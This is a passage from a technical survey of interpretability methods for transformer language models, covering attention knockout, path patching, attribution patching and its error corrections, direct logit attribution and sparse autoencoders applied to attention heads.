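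Results from newer models give another reason for caution. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), severing attention in the layers where effects were most concentrated reduced the average indirect effect by 31.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL but by only 8.3 per cent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a more recent model of about the same size. Yet blocking whole attention modules in Qwen's early layers substantially reduced the model's ability to produce facts. The researchers concluded that blocking is the more reliable test of attention. But the two methods also measure different things, since severing tests whether one restored state acts through a module, while blocking removes everything the module contributes.

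Researchers also use severing to choose which layers to edit. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) explain that MEMIT, a method for changing facts stored in a model's weights, edits five consecutive layers ending at the layer with the highest average indirect effect in the severed analysis. They object that this choice depends on only one of the five layers, and also consider the window with the highest moving average.

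### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops one position from reading another. Before the softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights, the model adds a mask that is minus infinity for all later tokens, which is how it keeps each position from looking ahead. Geva and colleagues set further entries of the mask to minus infinity. To stop position $r$ from attending to an earlier position $c$ in layer $l$, they set

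$$M_{rc}^{(l,h)} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

The weight from $r$ to $c$ is then zero in every head of that layer. Geva and colleagues applied this to windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They found that the last position takes in information about the relation before information about the subject.

Knockout blocks attention between two positions and leaves the rest of the head output in place. If "in" can no longer attend to "Needle" in "The Space Needle is located in", the heads at "in" can still attend to "Space" and "is". Patching a head output would replace what that head took from all of these tokens, but would change only one head. Knockout can therefore locate a transfer of information between two tokens without identifying which head is responsible.

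The attention weights must still sum to one, so the softmax scales up those that remain. Write $\alpha_{rc}$ for the weight on the blocked token and $v_c$ for its transformed vector $x_c W_V W_O$. For a head whose inputs are otherwise unchanged, the output $o_r$ becomes

$$o_r' = \frac{o_r - \alpha_{rc}\, v_c}{1 - \alpha_{rc}}$$

If the blocked token had a weight of 0.6, every other token's contribution becomes 2.5 times as large. The distortion can be worse for an attention sink, which has a large weight but often a very short vector. Blocking a sink with a weight of 0.8 and a zero vector would make the head's output five times as long without removing any information from it.

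Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention from the last position to the first substantially lowered the probability of the answer, whichever token came first. In many factual prompts, the first token belongs to the subject. Blocking the subject positions lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent, but by only up to 40 per cent when the first position was left open. Some of this difference could come from subject information at the first position, but the effect also occurs with other tokens there. Geva and colleagues attribute it to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Rescaling is plausibly part of the cause, since the first token is typically an attention sink.

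Knockout can also miss a transfer. If an experimenter blocks the edge from "Needle" to "in" in layers 20 to 28, a head in layer 10 may already have copied the subject's identity to "in". Or heads may copy it from "Needle" to "is" in layer 15 and then from "is" to "in" in layer 22, bypassing the blocked edge. Geva and colleagues blocked a range of layers to reduce the first problem. To address the second, the experimenter would also have to block intermediate tokens, which removes more of the model's normal computation.

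Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers in GPT-2 XL. Relation and subject information arrived in mostly the same order across window sizes, but blocking the relation tokens in a single layer made no noticeable difference. Wider windows remove more edges and, as expected, produced larger drops. Apart from the rescaling problem, a large drop is good evidence that the model needs the blocked edges, while a small drop may only mean that the information crossed through other edges.

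A more selective intervention changes only part of one head's attention computation. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a vision-language model, replaces the image keys that one head uses to compute its attention scores. Four heads share each set of keys in that model, so the study recomputes the image-token scores for only one of them. It leaves that head's values and its scores for text tokens unchanged.

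### Path patching

To find out whether one head influences another, an experimenter can use path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced. The method needs a *sender*, the head whose output changes, and a *receiver*, a later component that may use that change. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head. For a query, the procedure has four runs:

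1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all head outputs and the score.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output. Hold every other head output at its clean value, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the query that the receiver would compute from the resulting residual stream.
4. Run the clean prompt with its original sender output, and replace only the receiver's query with the recorded one. Recompute everything after the receiver as usual.

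Let $\tilde q$ be the query from the third run. The effect of the path is then

$$Y(x) - Y(x,\, q = \tilde q)$$

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. Restoring the sender's clean output in the fourth run removes the sender's effect on everything except the chosen input. The method therefore restricts the route between sender and receiver, but the receiver's altered output can still affect the prediction by any route.

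The experiment detects a different kind of influence depending on whether it patches the receiver's query, key or value. Patching the query tests whether the sender helps determine where the receiver attends. Patching a key tests whether the sender changes how much attention a source token receives, and patching a value tests whether it changes what the receiver copies from that token. The sender must write to the same position as the receiver to affect its query, and to the position the receiver reads from to affect a key or value.

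Researchers define a direct path differently. Wang and colleagues let MLPs recompute, so a change that goes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), which studies a transformer that ranks search results, describes a version that freezes all activations other than the sender's and recomputes only the receiver, which excludes paths through MLPs. The two methods can give different results when an MLP has to transform the sender's output before the receiver can use it.

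The receiver can also be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its scores. Path patching then measures the head's effect on the prediction, excluding any effect that passes through later heads. Wang and colleagues used this method to identify the name movers in GPT-2 small, then worked backwards to the heads that influence them. If the experimenter freezes the MLPs too, only the final layer normalisation and the output matrix remain between the head output and the scores.

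In the earlier constructed example, putting the corrupted output of one head into the clean run lowered the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.1, an effect of 0.9. Suppose path patching to the final state lowers it to 3.7 and path patching to a later head's query lowers it to 3.5. The direct path accounts for 0.3 and the query path for 0.5 when measured separately. The remaining 0.1 could come from other paths or from interactions between paths, since path effects need not add up to the total.

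Wang and colleagues call a head's effect on the final state a direct effect, and its effect through other heads an indirect effect. In mediation analysis, both are parts of the head's indirect effect. Freezing the other heads prevents them from compensating for the change, so a head can have a large direct effect in their sense even if replacing its output in an ordinary run barely changes the prediction.

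Testing every path takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads with the sender in an earlier layer than the receiver, and each receiver has three inputs, which makes 28,512 combinations before counting token positions. Wang and colleagues therefore started from the output and searched only for senders to heads they had already found important. *APP* (2025) automates this search and combines it with pruning for the task. It requires stronger effects from senders that are further from the receiver, and adds no senders for a receiver if none has an effect above a minimum. Any such search can miss a head whose influence is spread over many weak paths.

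### Testing an explanation of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from single connections to sets of paths. The experimenter lists the paths that are important according to an explanation, then feeds the original text to those paths and a different text to all others. If the explanation is right, the model's performance should stay the same. This is the same check described earlier for a complete set of components, but applied to paths.

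The method was tested on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. For instance, after a text that mentions "Nathan", GPT-2 readily completes a new "N" with "athan". In the standard explanation, a head in an earlier layer records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head uses that record to attend to "athan" and copies it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. They examined two induction heads in the second layer, using 100,000 passages of web text. For each token they recorded how much patching changed the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let $L_P$ be the loss when only the paths in set $P$ receive the original text, and let $L_0$ be the loss when every path through the induction heads receives the other text. With $L$ for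 the original loss and $E$ for the average over tokens, the proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{E\,|L_P - L|}{E\,|L_0 - L|}$$

The denominator was 0.702. With absolute values, improvements on some tokens cannot cancel losses on others. Each of the first three explanations below restricts only one input of the induction heads. The fourth combines these restrictions, and each of the last three adds paths to the explanation before it.

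| Paths that keep the original text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Values: only the copied token, with no earlier head in between | 64.1% |
| Queries: only the current token, with no earlier head in between | 48.7% |
| Keys: only what the previous-token head writes | 53.3% |
| All three restrictions together | 28.2% |
| Adding each token's own route through the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Adding up to three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
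| Adding the copied token itself to the keys of one induction head | 73.5% |

The standard explanation accounts for little more than a quarter of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Most of the rest comes from identifiable paths. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, so the induction heads can read a token through them as well as directly. Matching several recent tokens also helps, because a longer match is better evidence that a sequence is repeating.

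The researchers found the last addition by looking for tokens on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many of these tokens had appeared before but did not continue a repeated sequence. One of the two heads seemed to also attend to words that are likely to recur regardless of what comes before them. Before the last addition, the unexplained effect was 24 per cent of the baseline on tokens where induction helps, and 54 per cent on a set of less common repeated tokens. A head can therefore fit the standard description of an induction head and still do other things, which a test limited to repeated sequences would miss.

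A high score means that the listed paths are sufficient on the texts tested, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, in which any majority is enough to reproduce the result, so the test cannot detect that the others took part. Two important paths may also appear unimportant if their effects cancel on the tested texts, though they might not cancel elsewhere. The proportion also depends on the baseline. If removing the relevant information makes the model confidently wrong, the denominator becomes very large and even a poor explanation can score close to 100 per cent.

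### Following one path from input to output

In Wang and colleagues' method, an altered receiver can affect the prediction by many routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, restrict the whole route from the input to the scores. The name stands for Isolating Path Effects. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, the method calculates how a change in the input to $a$ would alter each output in turn:

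$$\Delta_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a)$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

Here $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the components' inputs on the clean prompt, and $x_a'$ is the input to $a$ on the other prompt. The method adds $\Delta_c$ to the clean final state of the residual stream and recomputes the scores. Because each step passes on only the change from the previous component, the result excludes side routes such as $a$ to $c$. Scoring a path requires recomputing only the components on it. Replacing $\Delta_a$ with $-f_a(x_a)$ instead removes the path's contribution.

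The search for important paths starts at the scores and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path contributes no more than its final part, which may not be true because earlier components could have strong effects that cancel out in the partial path's measured effect.

Brunello and colleagues compared their results with the name-copying circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand in GPT-2 small. With a threshold of 0.0001, Brunello's search recovered 97.5 per cent of the circuit's components and 47.6 per cent of its connections. These figures measure only how much of the known circuit the method found. A low threshold makes high recovery easier because it admits more components, including some from outside the circuit.

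A public benchmark gives a more demanding comparison. One of its measures is the gap between the proposed circuit's performance and the full model's, where zero is the best score. On the name task in GPT-2, Isolating Path Effects scored 0.02 when it used a second prompt and 0.28 when it removed paths instead. The best rival method also scored 0.02, and a random circuit scored 0.75. In the larger Qwen-2.5, the version with a second prompt scored 0.57, not far from the random circuit's 0.72, while the best rival scored 0.01.

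Brunello and colleagues suggest that their search found too few connections in Qwen, which has many more layers and therefore many more paths. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Finding the paths worth isolating takes a lot of computation, even though isolating one exactly takes little. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version of the search unsuitable for much larger models.

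The table compares these interventions with ordinary patching of a head output.

| Intervention | What it holds fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a head output | Nothing after the head | How much does this output matter by all routes together? |
| Severing | Later MLP or attention outputs at one position, at their corrupted values | Does a restored state depend on these modules for its effect? |
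| Attention knockout | The attention weight between two positions, at zero in chosen layers | Does one position need to read the other directly in these layers? |
| Path patching to a head | All other head outputs, until the change reaches the receiver | Does the sender affect the prediction through this input of the receiver? |
| Path patching to the final state | All other head outputs | Does the head affect the scores without the help of later heads? |
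| Patching all paths outside a chosen set | The original text on the chosen paths | Are these paths sufficient for the behaviour? |
| Isolating Path Effects | Everything outside one complete path | How much does this single route contribute? |

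## Estimating many indirect effects from gradients

Exact activation patching needs a separate run of the model, or forward pass, for every head, position and prompt pair. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each one at each position of a single 100-token pair takes 120,000 forward passes. Testing 1,000 such pairs takes 120 million. Patching single MLP neurons takes even more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the count at 2.7 billion for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

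*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from three passes through the model. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when an internal value changes slightly.

### A first-order estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, argues that replacing one head's output is usually a small change to the whole computation, so a straight line should approximate its effect. Let $a$ be the head output in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ the replacement from the other prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. Write $Y(a)$ for the score as a function of this one output. The first-order Taylor approximation is

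$$Y(a+\delta) - Y(a) \;\approx\; \nabla Y(a)\cdot\delta$$

The left side is the exact effect of the patch. The right side multiplies each coordinate of the difference by the gradient for that coordinate and adds up the products. Estimating denoising effects takes four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save every head output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save every head output.
3. Make one backward pass from the corrupted run's score. This gives the gradient for every head output at every position.
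4. For each head and position, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two saved outputs.

The last step is simple arithmetic that takes little compute. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. For the GPT-2 XL example, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving. For noising effects, the gradient comes from the clean run instead.

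In a toy case, the head output is a single number $a$ and the score is $Y(a) = a - 0.25a^2$. The patch moves $a$ from 0 to 2, so the exact change is $Y(2) - Y(0) = 1$. The slope, $1 - 0.5a$, is 1 at the starting point, which gives an estimate of $1 \times 2 = 2$, twice the true effect. If the patch instead moves $a$ from 2 to 0, the slope at the starting point is 0, so the estimate is 0, although the exact change is −1.

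Overestimates do little harm if the researcher then patches the highest-ranked heads exactly, because those runs reveal the error. A false zero is worse because nobody would check that head.

Nanda compared gradient estimates with exact patches on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs and for queries, keys and values, but poor for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. Layer normalisation is part of the reason. It rescales the vector to a fixed length, so a small change in the direction the vector already points has no effect, and the gradient estimate omits that part of the patch even though replacing the whole stream is a large change.

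The estimate for a layer's attention output equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head equals the sum of its estimates at each position. These sums hold because the approximation is linear, and they may not hold for exact effects.

### Saturation and cancellation

The attention softmax is nearly flat when a weight is close to zero or one. Suppose a token's attention score exceeds the combined score of the others by 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Replacing its key with the one from the other prompt would lower that margin to −6 and the weight to 0.002. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03, but the true fall is 0.995.

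Kramár and colleagues found many large misses of this kind among queries and keys. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the query or key from the other prompt, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. But the correction covers only the queries and keys that the experimenter patches. If a patched head output changes where a later head attends, the estimate still relies on a linear approximation of that later head's softmax.

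Estimates can also fail when a head's effects through different routes nearly cancel. Say a head raises the score by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is close to zero and the head drops out of the ranking.

AtP\* addresses this problem with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −1.8 leaves the 2.0 uncancelled. In a 12-layer model, with GradDrop's scaling, the average would be about 0.18, large enough for the head to be noticed. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that much computation if the passes share intermediate results.

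Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried, including patching random groups of components, and correcting for queries and keys usually improved it further. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, with Beijing as the corrupted city, this correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

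The evidence for GradDrop is more mixed. Of the three neurons with the worst misses that it repaired, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop's benefit also shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

They take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so the results are not exactly average indirect effects. A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half keeps a high rank, whereas in an average indirect effect its positive and negative effects would cancel.

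### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients address saturation by a different route. Instead of using the slope at one end, the method moves the activation gradually from $a$ to $a'$ and averages the slopes along the way:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla Y(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

In the toy case, the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is 0.5 and the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is exact. For a saturated softmax, the path crosses the steep region, which the gradient at the starting point doesn't capture.

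Applied to one head at a time, this method approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but it makes little practical sense because ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes per head, whereas exact patching takes one forward pass. A faster version moves all components together, so the number of passes depends only on the number of steps. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this version instead measures how much each connection contributes while everything else is changing too. A head's score then includes its interactions with other heads.

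### Curvature in later layers

Zhang and Wang analyse the error of attribution patching by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$Y(a+\delta) - Y(a) = \nabla Y(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the head output, describes how the gradient changes as the output changes. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ bounds how fast $H$ changes along the path. In the toy case, the second derivative is −0.5 everywhere, so the quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-0.5) \times 2 = -1$. Adding it to the first estimate of 2 gives 1, which is exact because a quadratic function has no remainder.

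For a head output, all of this curvature comes from later computation: the softmax of later heads, the MLPs, layer normalisation and the final score. Zhang and Wang tested how much the later network matters for MLP neurons by comparing the curvature of the whole network with that of the neuron's own activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than making no correction.

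They conclude that earlier remedies, including AtP\*, are too local. That criticism applies to AtP\*'s treatment of queries and keys, but not to GradDrop as Kramár and colleagues describe it, because GradDrop changes the gradients that pass through later layers.

#### The reliability score

Dividing the quadratic term by the first-order estimate gives a warning sign for each head:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla Y(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

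A score near zero means that curvature hardly matters, and a score near one means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the toy case the score is $2/4 = 0.5$, and the error is half the estimate. When the first-order estimate is zero, as it is for the patch in the opposite direction, Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite, which flags the head that the first-order estimate missed.

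On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of all components, including 89 per cent of the heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half. Only about a third of the flags were correct. When Zhang and Wang grouped components by effect size, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in all but the quarter with the smallest effects. Many of the false alarms were therefore probably for components whose effects are too small for anyone to select them.

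#### The second-order correction

The Hessian is too large to compute in full for every component, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ is a single number, and differentiating it in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

When $\delta$ is large, even a quadratic curve may be a poor fit. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each one. With $a_k = a + (k/K)\,\delta$, the estimate is

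$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla Y(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right]$$

The bound on the remaining error falls with the square of $K$, while the cost rises in proportion to $K$.

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the John and Mary task.

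| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

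Across all heads, the one-step correction reduced the median error by 72 to 90 per cent in four models. The reduction was often much smaller for the most important heads, as the table shows. On Pythia's name task, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error because the patches were too large for a quadratic fit. Using five steps removed most of the added error.

The estimates remain weakest on factual recall, where the error after five steps was still between 32 and 64 per cent in every model. More steps may not help much. Integrated gradients on one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia's name task the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. This suggests that the patch the gradients describe differs in some way from the patch in the reference runs, in which case not all of the remaining error comes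 from curvature.

In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 responds to repeated names. Its true effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 clearly marked the original estimate as unreliable, though the actual error was 3.4 times that estimate. Such corrections mattered mainly for heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit and hardly changed the overall ranking.

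#### What the correction costs

For models with at least 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients run on one head at a time. Exact patching is the more relevant comparison. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so patching them all individually takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, while ten-step integrated gradients take 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes. The second-order correction also takes more compute than an exact patch if it handles only one head at a time.

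To save time, one calculation has to serve many heads, and Zhang and Wang describe extracting all the corrections from one combined product. But the part of that product belonging to head $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The correction for patching head $i$ alone needs only the term with $j = i$. The combined calculation also includes terms for interactions with other heads, so it has the same drawback as moving all components together in integrated gradients.

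The reliability score is of limited use for deciding whether to apply the one-step correction to a head, because computing the score already gives the quadratic term, and the correction then takes no extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which heads should get a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

### Learning from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches of a few components to correct gradient estimates. An exact patch gives a component's true effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, the patch can help correct their estimates too. In an example from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Errors on the same prompt also tended to share a sign, and each component's error tended to recur on other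 prompts.

Guided-AP has a version for single prompts, which was tested on MLP neurons. It makes 256 exact patches per layer. It uses 64 of them to check a sample of both small and large estimates, and adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the other 192 on the largest remaining estimates. Using the median prevents a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. For example, if five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.50, the median is −0.03 but the mean is −0.124.

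Zhang and colleagues corrected the estimates using the median error from a representative sample. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the largest estimates. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

The version for many prompts is more relevant to average indirect effects, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads. They made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, calculated the average error for each head they patched, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although it corrected the estimates for at most 18 per cent of heads.

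The same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The calibration patched heads with large estimates on particular prompts, and their errors there may not have been typical. Calibration also becomes worthwhile only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. Meng and colleagues' sample of 1,000 facts falls within that range, so a study of that size might do as well to measure the largest estimated effects exactly by patching.

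These experiments also support the concern that second-order corrections are slow. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. On Gemma-2-9B, a four-step correction of 256 neurons took about 132 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds.

### From screening to exact patches

In a model as small as GPT-2 small, a researcher can patch every head exactly and skip the estimates. In larger models, or when each position needs its own measurement, it makes sense to screen with gradients first. The researcher then flags doubtful heads: those near the cut-off, those with high reliability scores (if computed), and those whose queries or keys move a saturated attention weight. Finally, the researcher patches the flagged heads and the highest-ranked ones exactly and uses those results instead of the estimates.

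The screen may still have missed some heads without any warning. Kramár and colleagues check for them by patching random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets with and without it, and calculate an upper limit on its possible effect. The limit is reliable only if the components' separate effects roughly add up.

An approximation can be no more informative than the exact patch it estimates, and how informative that patch is depends on the prompt pair. If a head writes the same vector on both prompts, $\delta$ is zero, so the gradient estimate, the second-order correction and exact patching all miss the head. If the prompts differ in too many ways, even a perfect estimate mixes several effects. In Zhang and Wang's factual tests, for example, the corrupted prompt had a random token in one fixed position, which can disrupt the grammar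 as well as the fact.

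## Identifying what information a head's output contains

A head's indirect effect measures how much its output affects the prediction, not what information the output contains. The output may contain the answer, information that a later MLP turns into the answer, or a signal that makes a later head attend to the right token. To tell these cases apart, researchers translate the output vector into tokens, split it into simpler features, or patch only part of it.

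### Projecting the output onto the vocabulary

*Direct logit attribution* measures how much a head output adds to each token's logit without help from any later component. It relies on the fact that the final state of the residual stream is a sum of outputs. The researcher runs the prompt, saves the head output $o$ at the last position, and saves the scale factor $\sigma$ that the final layer normalisation used in that run. Dividing $o$ by $\sigma$ and multiplying by the output matrix gives one number per token. Sorting these numbers shows which tokens the head raises or lowers most. The head's contribution to the logit difference between a right answer $r$ and a wrong answer $r'$ is

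$$\frac{o \cdot (u_r - u_{r'})}{\sigma}$$

Here $u_r$ is the output matrix's vector for token $r$, adjusted for the fixed linear parts of the normalisation. With $\sigma$ fixed, the contributions of all components add up to the full logit difference, apart from a constant. The method needs one run of the model and no patching.

Direct logit attribution works well for heads that write the answer, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small, and studies of factual recall use it to sort heads. Its main failure is that it ignores a head's effects through later layers. In the earlier constructed example, replacing a head's output lowered the logit difference by 0.9, and only 0.3 of that went straight to the final state. If none of the 0.3 passed through an MLP, direct logit attribution would register 0.3 and miss the other 0.6. Outputs at earlier positions have no direct effect, since the model computes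 its prediction from the last position.

Projecting head outputs onto the vocabulary misses a type of head in the name task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified. These heads mostly write a signal equivalent to "don't attend to the name in first position" or "don't attend to the name in second position", which the name movers in layers 9 to 11 use in their queries. A position signal need not resemble any name, so its projection onto the vocabulary may look like noise even though the prediction depends on it.

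Direct logit attribution can also overstate a head's importance. It counts a head's full contribution even if a later MLP cancels it, and detecting the cancellation requires an intervention. It also gives a high score to a head that raises the logit for "Seattle" on every prompt, even though that head carries no information about the landmark. Comparing the head's contributions on two matched prompts reveals this.

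### Splitting attention outputs into features

A *sparse autoencoder* can describe content that doesn't correspond to an output token. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to attention. For each layer, they took every head's weighted sum of value vectors, before the output matrix $W_O$, and placed these sums end to end in one vector $z$. The autoencoder approximates it as

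$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(z)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features. Because $z$ covers the whole layer, a feature can combine the outputs of several heads.

Each head occupies its own block of $z$, so every feature direction splits into blocks $d_{i,k}$, one per head $k$. Kissane and colleagues estimate a head's share of a feature from the lengths of these blocks:

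$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

This share is the same for every prompt. *Direct feature attribution* instead explains a feature on one particular prompt. Before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, a feature's strength is a linear function of $z$, so it splits exactly into contributions from each head. With the attention weights held fixed, each head's contribution splits further by source token. For example, one feature in a two-layer model responds to the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, and direct feature attribution traces it to the earlier "board".

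To test the autoencoders, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's actual vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's loss. They scored the reconstruction on a scale where 100 per cent means no added loss and zero means it was no better than a vector of zeros. They also inspected 30 random features per layer and judged whether each had a clear meaning. The table gives some of the results.

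| Model and layer | Average number of active features | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The loss scores somewhat overstate how good the reconstructions are, because they use a baseline that replaces a layer's output with zeros, which can raise the loss a lot. At layer 8, the reconstruction still raises the loss about a quarter as much as zeros do, so what the autoencoder leaves out affects the model's predictions. The interpretability figures are based on human judgement and small samples.

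Kissane and colleagues then looked at the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads do several unrelated things.

The texts on which a feature is strongest suggest what it means, but they don't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, an experimenter can change the feature's strength, leave the rest of $z$ alone, and let the later layers recompute. Kissane and colleagues report finding causally relevant features in the name task with this kind of analysis.

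Strongly activating texts also don't show what suppresses a feature. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such examples with explicit rules. They trained a separate autoencoder for every head in GPT-2 small, then used the head's weights to calculate which pairs of input features activate each output feature. In one case, an earlier "If" followed by "then" explained most of a feature's activity. They illustrate how suppression could work with an invented example in which a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. The head attends to "Montreal" and copies information that lowers the feature's activation.

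They found such suppressing rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. They also found a few features that depend on whether one word occurs more often than another. About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 strongest activations of a feature from 100 texts where it was inactive. It didn't include weak activations, where a description is most likely to fail.

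### Explaining where a head attends

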